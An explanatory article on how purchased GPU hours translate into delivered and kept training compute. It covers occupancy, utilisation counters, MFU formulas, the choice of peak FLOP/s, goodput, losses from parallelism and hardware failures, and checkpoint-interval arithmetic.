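# Hardware Utilisation and Delivered Compute in AI Research and Training

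## From money to computation: the steps and where compute is lost

Hardware utilisation is the ratio of the work a machine does to the work it could do at full speed. In artificial intelligence the machines are mostly specialised chips, and the companies that train AI models pay for them by the hour, as rent to a cloud provider or as the running cost of chips they own. The amount of computation they get for the same hourly cost varies a lot. A chip in the middle of a long training run calculates almost without a break, while one that a researcher has reserved for debugging may sit idle for most of an afternoon.

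The difference matters to anyone outside a company who wants to know how much computation goes into its models. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers seldom publish a breakdown of their computing, so outside estimates usually start from a budget or a number of chips. Converting either figure into a count of operations takes several steps, and compute is lost at most of them.

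### Chips, operations and rated speed

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs for computer graphics, but the design also suits neural network training, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The usual reference chip is the H100, which the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in 2022. According to NVIDIA (2022), its main version has 528 "Tensor Cores", circuits that multiply two grids and add the products to a running total.

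A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. Chips do a multiplication and the addition that follows it in a single instruction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, warns in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that some measuring software counts this pair as one operation, while chip specifications count two. Mixing the conventions causes a factor-of-two error, even before accounting for utilisation.

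A chip's peak is the most FLOP/s it can do by specification, and it depends on the number format. BF16 uses 16 bits for each number, while FP8 uses 8, which is faster but less precise. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of FLOP/s) in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications when a network has zeros in a regular pattern. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet (2024) halves them for work without sparsity, and Epoch AI's guide treats sparsity as irrelevant to training. The BF16 peak without sparsity is therefore 989 teraFLOPS, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and estimates of training compute normally use that number. Using 1,979 instead doubles the estimate. The peak also varies between versions of the chip, and the H100 NVL reaches only about 835 teraFLOPS on the same basis.

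A GPU-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it does any computation. Companies pay by the GPU-hour, although the number doesn't show which chip was used or what it did.

### What a laboratory runs

The best-known use of this hardware is the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. It covers pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, and post-training, in which further training turns it into an assistant or a software agent. Post-training can also take a lot of compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a four-week reinforcement learning campaign (training by trial and reward) on about 10,500 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips. If the company held every chip throughout, that comes to about 7 million GPU-hours.

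Developers also use a great deal of compute before and around the final run. Researchers train small versions of a model to see whether an idea helps, then larger ones to see whether it still helps at scale. Epoch AI notes that the industry calls these "derisking runs". Researchers also debug code on real chips, evaluate half-trained models, use existing models to generate training data, and train some models that the company never releases. R&D compute includes all of this work and the final runs, but not serving customers. At the three developers for which Denain and Wu could make an estimate, final runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending.

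These definitions don't cleanly separate the final run from everything else. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models, gives two examples. To make post-training data, the team had a model write typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and then selected among them, so most of the computation behind that data went into discarded answers. At each stage of post-training, the team also averaged models from different experiments, so some experimental runs contributed to the released models.

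Final-run compute and total compute can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop it when experiments are counted. It infers the higher total from OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. This inference holds only if OpenAI did not get far fewer FLOP per dollar.

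### The chain from dollars to a kept result

Five conversions separate a budget from the computation that ends up in a result somebody keeps.

| From | To | Factor | What takes compute away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | GPU-hours paid for | 1 ÷ price per GPU-hour | Higher prices |
| GPU-hours paid for | GPU-hours held by jobs | Occupancy | Chips that no job wants or can use |
| GPU-hours held by jobs | Hours in which jobs run | Running share | Start-up, crashes, waiting |
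| Hours in which jobs run | FLOP performed | 3,600 × peak × MFU | Memory and network slower than the arithmetic |
| FLOP performed | FLOP that feed a kept result | Kept share | Repeated steps, failed runs, abandoned ideas |

As a formula:

```
delivered compute = (dollars ÷ price per GPU-hour) × occupancy × running share
                    × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × MFU

kept compute      = delivered compute × kept share
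```

Delivered compute is the FLOP actually performed for the hardware paid for. The 3,600 turns hours into seconds.

Occupancy falls short of 100% even when jobs are queuing for chips. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens in Google's data centres, which mostly use TPUs, the company's own AI chips. A large job needs all its chips at once, often in a particular arrangement on the network, and the free chips may be too scattered for any queued job to use. Operators also deliberately leave some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

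Once a job has its chips, it still has to load its program and data, save copies of the partly trained model (checkpoints), and restart after failures. The time this takes determines the running share.

Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, measures how fully the chips are used while a job runs. It is the FLOP/s that the model's calculations require at the achieved training speed, divided by the chips' peak FLOP/s. For example, the H100s used in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, averaged 558 teraFLOP/s each against a peak of 989, an MFU of 56%. The training was modest, taking about 15,632 GPU-hours, or roughly five days on 128 chips. At 5.58e14 FLOP/s per chip, that comes to about 3.1e22 FLOP.

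Chips can lose the missing 44% even while running, because they spend part of each second fetching numbers from memory or exchanging results with other chips, and peak ignores both. Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming an MFU of 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak but slower memory and slower links between chips. That range is lower than Epoch AI's usual default. Some ways of measuring MFU already include part of the stoppage time.

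This is where a careless product goes wrong, because it is easy to subtract the same loss twice. Google's engineers avoid it by construction. Their measure, ML Productivity Goodput, multiplies three shares, and the chip-time that survives one share is the starting point for the next:

- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at the same moment. It is stricter than occupancy. If a job needs 1,000 chips and holds 999 while it waits for the last one, occupancy counts 999 chips as taken and scheduling goodput counts none.
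- Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it later saves. Work done after the last checkpoint and before a crash does not count.
- Program goodput compares the time the calculation would take at peak speed with the time it does take, which makes it a close relative of MFU.

The shares also depend on one another. If engineers speed up the program, the useful steps take less time but start-up and saving take as long as before, so runtime goodput falls even though the fleet gets more done. If the chips were waiting for ordinary processors to supply data, the same improvement raises program goodput, lowers runtime goodput and leaves overall productivity unchanged. Multiplying one company's MFU by another's goodput may therefore give a figure that doesn't match any real cluster.

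### An illustrative $100 million

As an illustration with round inputs, suppose a company spends $100 million at $2 per H100-hour, which buys 50 million GPU-hours. At the H100's dense BF16 peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, those hours would give 50 million × 3,600 × 9.89e14, or about 1.8e26 FLOP. Now suppose the company spends the whole sum either on one long training run or on research.

| | Training run | Research |
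|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours paid for | 50 million | 50 million |
| FLOP at peak | 1.8e26 | 1.8e26 |
| Occupancy | 95% | 80% |
| Goodput | 90% | inside the MFU figure |
| MFU | 38% | 15% |
| FLOP | 5.8e25 | 2.1e25 |
| Share of peak | 32% | 12% |

Goodput is the share of a job's time that advances the result, rather than being lost to stoppages, restarts or repeated work. The research column has no separate entry for goodput because the 15% figure already averages over all the hours that jobs hold chips, including pauses.

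The inputs for the training run are fairly reasonable. Google's scheduling goodput, a stricter measure than occupancy, was above 95% for jobs of every size, though this covers only one company's fleet, which runs much besides training. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time for Llama 3. An MFU of 38% is a little above the range that Denain and Wu assume and well below the 56% in *Deep Ignorance*. The research inputs are much less well supported. Denain and Wu state that R&D work uses GPUs less well than final runs do, and they give plausible reasons (waits between runs, failed jobs, debugging) but no measurements, so 80% and 15% are only plausible placeholders.

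The price is the input most likely to be out of date. Epoch AI assumed a general trend of $2 an hour, with a range of $1.50 to $3, when it analysed OpenAI's spending in 2024. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts actual transactions at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53 by mid-October 2026. At $2.74, the same $100 million buys 36 million hours, and every FLOP figure in the table falls by 27%.

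Dividing the research FLOP by the training FLOP gives a utilisation ratio, k, of about 0.37, so in this example a research dollar yields a little over a third of the computation that a training dollar does. If both kinds of work use the same chips at the same price, price and peak performance cancel out and k depends only on the utilisation factors.

### Idle chips and discarded results

People often use "waste" for both idle chips, which perform no FLOP, and discarded experiments, which perform all their FLOP but whose results someone then decides not to use.

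Suppose a laboratory holds 1,000 H100s for ten days, or 240,000 GPU-hours, and its chips achieve an MFU of 38% whenever they run. If the chips are idle half the time and every run contributes to the released model, delivered compute is about 1.6e23 FLOP, all of which goes into that model. If the chips run throughout but the researchers discard half the results, delivered compute is about 3.2e23 FLOP, and the released model still accounts for only 1.6e23. In the second case the researchers also learn which ideas do not work. Denain and Wu think this kind of knowledge has a market value, because a competitor who learns from others what works could reproduce a model for a fraction of the original cost.

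An estimate of total R&D compute should include discarded experiments. Multiplying the total by the share used for work that was kept gives only the compute that went into that work.

When a training run crashes and goes back to its last checkpoint, the chips repeat steps they have already done. They perform this computation, but it doesn't advance the run. Goodput excludes both repeated steps and stoppages, so the 5.8e25 FLOP in the example is strictly the computation that advanced the run. If the missing 10% had consisted entirely of repeated steps, the chips would have performed 6.4e25 FLOP. Delivered compute lies between these two figures, and for a run that is going well the gap is too small to matter.

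Goodput, however, does not account for discarded experiments. Under Google's definition, an experiment that runs to the end and saves its checkpoints is fully productive, even if the team later discards the results.

### Two meanings of "effective compute"

Writers use the phrase "effective compute" for two quantities. Sometimes it means delivered compute, the rated capacity that remains after idle time and low MFU. In work on the pace of AI progress, it more often means compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, a run that uses it has twice the effective compute of an equally large run with the old method. Unlike a count of operations, this adjusted number depends on the baseline method and task chosen for comparison. NVIDIA also uses "effective" for speeds that assume sparsity, and Meta's "effective training time" for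 Llama 3 is a kind of goodput.

The two corrections usually have opposite effects. Accounting for utilisation lowers the compute of the $100 million training run from 1.8e26 FLOP to 5.8e25. If its method were three times as efficient as an older one, its effective compute in the algorithmic sense would be 1.7e26, close to the peak capacity of all the hours the company paid for. A reader who saw that number without its definition could easily conclude that the cluster had lost no compute.

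## Measuring utilisation, and how each measure can mislead

The $100 million example assumed an MFU of 38% for a training run and 15% for research. Replacing those assumptions with measurements means choosing among half a dozen numbers that people call utilisation. For the same chip in the same hour, the highest can be dozens of times the lowest. The measures range from occupancy, which doesn't reflect what the chip is doing, to MFU, which counts only the arithmetic a model needs.

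### Occupancy and the number in nvidia-smi

Calculating occupancy requires only the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. Occupancy counts a chip as used whenever a job holds it, even if the chip is idle.

Most people look at the percentage called "GPU utilisation" because it appears in nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that comes with NVIDIA's drivers. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which one or more kernels were executing. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. The percentage does not depend on how much of the chip the kernel uses.

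This is why a nearly idle chip can show 100% utilisation. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which share a kernel's work. As Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, a kernel that runs continuously on one SM meets the definition for the whole period, even if the other 107 are idle.

Ordinary training produces a milder version of the same error. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, ran almost 3,000 short training jobs on six kinds of GPU, one chip at a time, and varied the batch size (the number of examples the chip processes together) from 1 to 128. At batch size 1, MFU was around 1%, while GPU utilisation on the NVIDIA chips was already 40–55%. At batch size 128, MFU was 28–44%, but GPU utilisation had levelled off near 90% at a much smaller batch size.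 On AMD's MI210, GPU utilisation was 100% at every batch size, because AMD's counter works as an on/off flag. Power draw is not a reliable substitute either, since at batch size 1 the chips still drew about 60% of the power they drew at 128. These were small models on single chips, so the MFU values don't carry over to large clusters, but the mismatch between the measures probably does.

A low GPU utilisation reading is good evidence that a chip is idle, but a high one is weak evidence that it is working hard. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, describes the number to its customers as an occupancy signal.

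### Inside the chip

SM activity accounts for unused processors. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the documentation for its data-centre monitoring software, defines it as the fraction of time in which at least one warp (a group of 32 threads that execute together) was active on an SM, averaged over all the SMs. If one SM out of 108 is busy throughout, the reading is 0.9%. A reading of 20% can mean that a fifth of the SMs were active all the time, or that all of them were active a fifth of the time.

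A warp counts as active even while it is waiting for data from memory. NVIDIA treats a reading of 80% or more as necessary but not sufficient for effective use, and a reading below 50% as a likely sign of ineffective use.

The same software also offers "SM occupancy", which is the number of warps resident on an SM as a share of a maximum. It is unrelated to whether a job holds the chip. The maximum can be either the hardware's limit or the limit set by a routine's own resource needs. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, found that one attention routine keeps 7.6 warps on each SM of an H100, which is 12% of the hardware limit of 64 but 95% of the routine's limit of 8.

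Tensor activity is the fraction of clock cycles in which the Tensor Core pipeline was active. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which runs on Tensor Cores, so this measure tracks useful work much more closely. CoreWeave treats it as an upper bound on MFU. It still differs from a count of useful FLOP because of clock speed and padding.

Tensor activity is a share of clock cycles, so it can stay high when a chip slows its clock and does less work per second. In a test in NVIDIA's documentation that runs only matrix multiplications on an A100, tensor activity settles at about 93%, but the speed is about 253 teraFLOP/s, or 81% of the chip's peak of 312. A reduced clock probably explains most of the difference between the two percentages.

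Padding arises because the H100 multiplies BF16 matrices in blocks of 64 rows and processes a full block even when there are fewer real rows. This matters most when a model is writing text, because each request then contributes only one row at a time. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that a reading based on compute throughput overstates the useful multiplication 64-fold with one request in a batch and 8-fold with eight. Even with 32 requests, the profiler showed about 72% when the blocks were only half full. Training uses much larger matrices and loses far less to padding. But developers also generate a lot of text for research, to make training data, evaluate models and supply reinforcement learning, and counters will overstate the useful computation most for that work.

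### Hardware FLOP utilisation and MFU

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) divides the operations a chip performs by the operations it could have performed at peak speed. It counts recomputation. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and recalculate them during the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. If a forward pass takes F operations, a backward pass takes about 2F, so a training step needs about 3F. With full recomputation the chip performs about 4F, so a run with an MFU of 30% would have an HFU of about 40%.

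MFU leaves the repeated forward pass out, since the model's mathematics doesn't require it. The usual formula is:

```
MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

FLOP per token ≈ 6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T
```

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, Q the size of each head and T the length of the sequence in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The approximation comes from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model, and later work such as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) also uses it. The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, done once in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, according to *MFU*, a guide to the training code of Harvard's Kempner Institute.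 The second term covers attention, in which the model compares each token with the others in its sequence.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives all the inputs for a model with 8.03 billion parameters. The count excludes the about 0.53 billion parameters in the input embedding, because the model looks values up in that table without multiplying. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of size 128, and the sequences are 8,192 tokens long.

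```
6 × (8.030 − 0.525) billion      = 45.0 billion
12 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 8,192       = 12.9 billion
FLOP per token                   = 57.9 billion
```

Suppose an H100 trains this model at 6,900 tokens per second, a speed invented to give a round answer. Training then requires 57.9 billion × 6,900, or about 400 teraFLOP/s, so the MFU is 400 ÷ 989, or 40%. Equivalently, 6,900 is 40% of the roughly 17,100 tokens per second that the chip would process at peak.

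The numerator depends on which operations are counted. Without the attention term, the same chip at the same speed has an MFU of 31%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* omits this term, which is reasonable for pre-training, where Reflection estimates the omitted work at about 2% of the total because each token attends only to its own document. In later training, Reflection used sequences of up to 512,000 tokens and reports an MFU of 7.7%, against 21% in steady pre-training. Documents can be much longer at that stage, so the omitted share is probably larger, and part of the drop in MFU may come from omitting the attention term.

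When a model contains more than one network, MFU also depends on which networks are counted. *Innata-0* (2026) gives two figures for the same 677 updates of a video-generation model. MFU is 25.3% if the count covers only the network being trained, and 31.0% if it also covers a second, fixed network that processes the video during each update. Both figures are legitimate because each update needs both networks.

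Errors can be larger for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so N should include only the parameters a token uses. The Kempner Institute suggests checking for a mistake of this kind whenever MFU is above 55%. It also considers an MFU below 25% on an H100 cluster a sign that something is wrong. That lower threshold seems too strict for mixture-of-experts models with many small experts. CoreWeave says these have a much lower MFU than dense models of similar size because the chips spend time passing tokens to one another.

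### The choice of peak

The choice of peak can change measured utilisation as much as a real inefficiency does. An H100 that delivers 400 teraFLOP/s is at 40% of its BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, but at 20% of its FP8 peak of 1,979. Dividing by the 756 teraFLOP/s peak of the slower PCIe version gives 53%.

The peak should match the number format that the program uses for most of its multiplications. The Kempner Institute's code divides by the BF16 peak, so a program training in FP8 will get an MFU that is too high, because the divisor is too small. The institute's guide mistakenly warns that the MFU will be too low by a factor of about two.

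When a program mixes formats, the right peak is an average weighted by the work done in each:

```
effective peak = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP in format 1 ÷ peak 1 + FLOP in format 2 ÷ peak 2 + ...)
```

If half the operations on an H100 use BF16 and half use FP8, the effective peak is about 1,319 teraFLOP/s, and 400 teraFLOP/s is 30% of it. Another approach is to use one format's peak throughout, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does when it divides the throughput of 4-bit training by the BF16 peak. The result is useful for comparing training speeds, but it doesn't measure how busy the 4-bit circuits are. It could in principle exceed 100%, because a chip's 4-bit peak is about four times its BF16 peak.

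An estimate of total compute can use any of these peaks, as long as it multiplies the utilisation figure by the same peak used to calculate that figure. Multiplying a 40% MFU calculated from the BF16 peak by the FP8 peak doubles the estimate.

### What NVIDIA found in its own clusters

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) compares these measures on real jobs at NVIDIA. The work began with an efficiency review of a group of the company's large internal clusters. Training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy. But teams have to change their own training code to log MFU, and only about a fifth of the workloads included the change. The other 80% of GPU-hours had no MFU data, so the 20% average presumably describes only the minority that did.

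Their answer was a measure that needs nothing from the training code. They call it Overall FLOP Utilisation (OFU), and derive it in two steps. First, a busy Tensor Core does a fixed number of FLOP per cycle, so tensor activity approximates the actual FLOP per cycle divided by the peak FLOP per cycle. Second, the peak in FLOP/s assumes that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed, so they multiply by the ratio of the actual clock to the maximum:

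```
OFU = tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)
```

The clock correction can be substantial, because chips slow down to limit heat and power. During one sustained matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 MHz, compared with a maximum of 1,830 MHz for Tensor Cores in the lower-precision formats. A chip running at that average could reach at most 74% of its peak, even with its Tensor Cores active in every cycle.

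Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on 3,500 isolated matrix multiplications for which they knew the correct reading. OFU was typically one or two percentage points too high, mostly because of padding, and correcting for the padding brought almost every reading within two points. They then compared OFU with the MFU that the training software logged for 608 jobs, which one research group had run on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025. The average MFU was 25.1% and the average OFU 25.0%, but on individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 points.

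| GPUs in job | Jobs | Average MFU | Average gap between MFU and OFU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% | 7.5 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% | 4.5 |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 3.6 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 |
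| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 |

MFU did not rise steadily with job size. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35.0%, while those on 5,888 chips averaged 13.6%, less than half the average for 8-chip jobs. Large training jobs are therefore not always efficient, but the table does not establish that size lowers MFU. The nine largest jobs all had nearly the same MFU, which suggests that they were repeated runs of one model, so differences between rows may reflect the model as much as the number of chips.

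The 25.1% average gives a job on 8 chips the same weight as a job on 5,888. Weighting each job by its number of chips lowers the average to about 23%. Calculating a true average per GPU-hour would also require the length of each job.

A counting error explains much of the 40.1% for the 288-chip jobs. One of these jobs, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, logged an MFU of 54.27% and looked like one of the best-performing jobs in the fleet. Hardware counters showed 25.58%. The model compressed its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software counted FLOP as if the experts worked on all 2,048, giving a total about three times too high. With the formula corrected, the MFU was 18.45%. Another group of jobs used a hybrid design that the software did not recognise, and one of them logged an MFU of 24.5% against an OFU of 15.6%. Leaving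 out the 82 jobs affected by either error raises the correlation between MFU and OFU from 0.53 to 0.78.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from wrong FLOP formulas, not from the counters. That looks right for these two cases, although the corrected 18% is still well below the counters' 26%. It is less clear for a third case, a video-generation model that logged an MFU of 26% while OFU was 34%. The MFU rose to 33% once the engineers added recomputation to the formula, but under the usual definition 26% was the correct MFU and 33% is the HFU. OFU is closer to HFU than to MFU because the counters also register repeated work.

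The counters were most useful for catching a simple mistake. A team training a robotics model on 256 H100s noticed that its OFU was lower than expected. Someone had left a PyTorch debugging option on in the shared code, so the GPUs stopped at every exchange of data while CPUs checked that the messages matched. Turning the option off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. Without the counters, the team might have kept wasting GPU hours, because researchers rarely calculate FLOP per token for such experiments.

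### The averaging window

MFU is an average over some period, and the same formula gives different results depending on which time is counted in the denominator. Over a training step, it reflects only the program's speed. Over a whole run it also reflects stoppages, and over a fleet it also reflects chips that no job is using, if the operator counts their hours.

Different measures of utilisation can give very different results, as Reflection's pre-training run for Beam shows. The run used 6,144 chips, took 21.9 days and had a goodput of 77.0%.

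| Period | MFU | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| Steady training steps | 21% | Memory and network delays |
| All steps the chips executed | 18% | Also slow running after restarts |
| All 21.9 days | about 14% | Also stoppages, repeated work and other uses of the cluster |

The 21% and the 18% differ because the chips took time to return to full speed after a restart, with a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal MFU. Reflection counts that slow period against average MFU and not against goodput, so the 18% is the figure to combine with goodput, and 18% × 77% gives the 14%. Using 21% instead gives 16%, which leaves out the slow periods. Applying goodput again to the 14% gives 11%, which counts the stoppages twice.

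Even the 14% needs care, because Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days and its goodput figure counts that time as lost. The run did lose that time, but the chips may have been doing other useful work. Over the remaining 20.2 days, goodput was about 83%.

Other sources define the period in ways that are easy to miss. The MFU of NVIDIA's 608 jobs covers only the time inside the training loop, so anyone using that 25% to convert a budget into FLOP still has to allow for start-up and idle chips. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tools for analysing AI workloads, uses an even shorter period for Google's TPUs, counting only the time when the chips were executing operations that carry a FLOP count. A chip that ran at 60% of peak for half of each second and then waited would get 60%, although its average over the whole second would be 30%.

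### Questions for a published figure

A published percentage is usable in an estimate if the source answers a few questions:

- Does it count time, cycles or FLOP? A GPU utilisation of 90% is compatible with an MFU of 30%.
- If it counts FLOP, which ones? The answer should cover recomputation, attention and, for mixture-of-experts models, whether N includes only the active parameters.
- Which chip and number format set the peak? A figure in FLOP/s per chip makes this question unnecessary.
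- Does the period include start-up, crashes and idle time?
- Which jobs does an average cover, and does it weight them by GPU-hours?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 430 teraFLOP/s per H100 for Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 8,192 chips with sequences of 8,192 tokens, and labels this a BF16 MFU of 43%. With 16,384 chips and sequences of 131,072 tokens, the figures are 380 teraFLOP/s and 38%. It is unclear whether these percentages cover only steady training or also include stoppages. Each belongs to a particular arrangement of the cluster, which suggests steady training. In that case, Meta's goodput of a little over 90% still applies, and the 43% becomes about 39% of peak over elapsed time. If the percentage already includes stoppages, 43% is the final figure, and applying goodput would understate the run's compute by about a tenth.

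## What a long training run loses

Meta's largest Llama 3 run lost most of its potential computation while the chips were running. If its MFU of 43% covers only steady training, about 57 of every 100 operations the chips could have done were lost during training steps, and about four more were lost to stoppages. Stoppages account for more of the loss in larger runs, and on 100,000 chips they can take more than half the time.

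### Why busy chips run below peak

Much of the loss starts with memory. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each, and an H100 chip has 80 GB of memory. During training, a common optimiser (the routine that adjusts the parameters) takes up six times as much memory as the model itself, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Engineers therefore have to split a large model across many chips, which then spend part of every step exchanging results.

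Large training runs usually combine three ways of splitting the work across chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups add up their gradients, the corrections to the parameters, after every step. In tensor parallelism, several chips share one matrix multiplication and swap partial results inside every layer. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each passes its output to the next. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, combined all three to train a model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, and reached 52% of peak throughput.

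A pipeline loses time because it has to fill at the start of each step and empty at the end. If it has p stages and handles m small batches per step, each chip waits for about (p − 1)/m as long as it calculates. With 16 stages and 60 small batches, a chip waits about 15/60, or a quarter, as long as it calculates, so it is idle for about a fifth of the total time.

Distance adds to the delay. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings. The delay between racks in one zone of a building is 7 times as long as the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. Meta therefore keeps the chips that share a copy of the model close together, and only gradient exchange crosses between buildings.

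Letting chips calculate while data is in transit is one of the main ways to raise MFU. In *MegaScale*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 chips and raised MFU from 47.7% to 65.3% by adding improvements one at a time. Calculating during data transfers gave 6.2 of the 17.6 points. Changes to the model's design gave 5.6, larger batches gave 3.0, and faster code for individual operations and other fixes gave the remaining 2.8. On 12,288 chips, their system reached 55.2%. The two tests may have differed in more than the number of chips, so the ten-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of scale. For Llama 3, doubling the chips from 8,192 to 16,384 lowered MFU from 43% to 41%. The total batch stayed the same size, so each group of chips had half as much to work on.

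The chips also have to wait for whichever one has the most work. The last stage of a pipeline calculates the model's final predictions and their error as well as running its share of the layers, so Meta gave the first and last stages one fewer layer each.

A slow machine holds up the rest in the same way. Jiang and colleagues found that some hosts took about 10% longer than others to do the same calculations, and removing them raised MFU by about 0.7%. MFU also fell gradually during a run, although the calculations took no longer than before. This happened because the software paused irregularly, for instance to clear unused memory, which delayed different chips at different moments.

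Delays from slow components are probably common. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by a Korean maker of GPU cluster software, cites two studies of other companies' clusters. In one, slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips, with an average delay of about 35%. The other found that such delays affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, and attributed them more to uneven work and software pauses than to faulty hardware.

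### From a fault to the next useful step

In ordinary training every step needs every chip, so one failure stops them all. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), a typical GPU fails once in 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about once a decade. Among 16,384 GPUs, one would then fail every five or six hours, not counting failures in cables, disks and software.

Recovery goes through several stages, and each takes time:

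1. Software or an engineer detects the fault. At ByteDance this takes about a minute if the program crashes with an error message. If it hangs, with chips waiting for one another and writing nothing to the logs, nobody may know until a timeout after 30 or 60 minutes. Wan and colleagues got detection down to a minute or less for most hardware faults by checking the machines every few seconds.
2. Somebody has to find the faulty machine. For a clear failure this takes 2 to 15 minutes. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and a GPU that gave wrong answers without reporting an error took more than eight hours of stress tests.
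3. The scheduler supplies a replacement. At Meta this can take five minutes if the job hands back all its chips and asks for a new set. Keeping a few spares ready makes it much faster.
4. The program restarts and the chips reconnect to one another. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.
5. Each machine loads its part of the last checkpoint. On the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied, loading the checkpoint and the training data took a median of 31 minutes.
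6. The chips repeat the steps they had done since that checkpoint. The first step can take several minutes at Meta, against a normal 20 seconds, because the program has to prepare its data and compile code.

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 pre-training, or one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47, for example to update software, and it attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Those problems stopped the run about once every four hours. Wan and colleagues cite 2.78 hours as the time between hardware failures, but that interval counts all 466 interruptions. Goodput stayed above 90%, so the run lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

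### The best interval between checkpoints

How much a run loses to failures depends partly on how often it saves a checkpoint. Let T be the time between checkpoints, δ how long each save delays training, M the mean time between failures, and R the time from a failure until training resumes.

The run spends δ on saving in every interval, a share of δ/T. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. One failure every M hours therefore costs a share of T/(2M) in repeated steps, and R/M in restart time. Adding these up gives:

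```
share of time lost ≈ δ/T + T/(2M) + R/M
```

Saving more often raises δ/T and lowers T/(2M), while R/M stays the same. The loss is smallest where the slope is zero:

```
−δ/T² + 1/(2M) = 0,  so  T = √(2 × δ × M)
```

The Young formula sets the interval between checkpoints at √(2δM), where δ is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the mean time between failures. At this interval, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work take the same amount of time, and together they take up a fraction √(2δ/M) of the run. The approximation works only when restarting and repeating half an interval take much less time than M.

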